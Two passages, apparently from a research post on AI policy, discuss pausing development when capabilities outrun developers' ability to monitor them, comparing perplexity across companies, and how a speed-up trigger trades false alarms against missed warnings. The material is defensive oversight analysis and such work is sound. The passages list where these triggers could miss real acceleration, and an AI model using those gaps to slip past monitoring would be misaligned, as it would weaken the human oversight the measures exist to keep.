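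A limit of this kind doesn't require anyone to know r or Q. Developers would have to stop when capabilities outran their ability to monitor them, whether the cause was automated research, more compute or a lucky discovery. But the measure has to be comparable across companies. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to the limit. Measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of texts would remove this distortion, though companies would have to agree on the texts and keep them out of training data.

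A trigger based on the speed of progress involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings. Suppose evaluators could measure a speed-up about as precisely as METR did at Anthropic, where an estimate of 1.9 had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a measured speed-up of 1.2 triggered a slowdown, evaluators would have a 13% chance of a false alarm when progress hadn't accelerated, and a 92% chance of detecting a true speed-up of 1.5. Raising the trigger to 1.5 would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 0.5%, but evaluators would miss a true speed-up of 1.5 half the time. METR needed about a year of data for that precision, which is longer than the fast case lasts.
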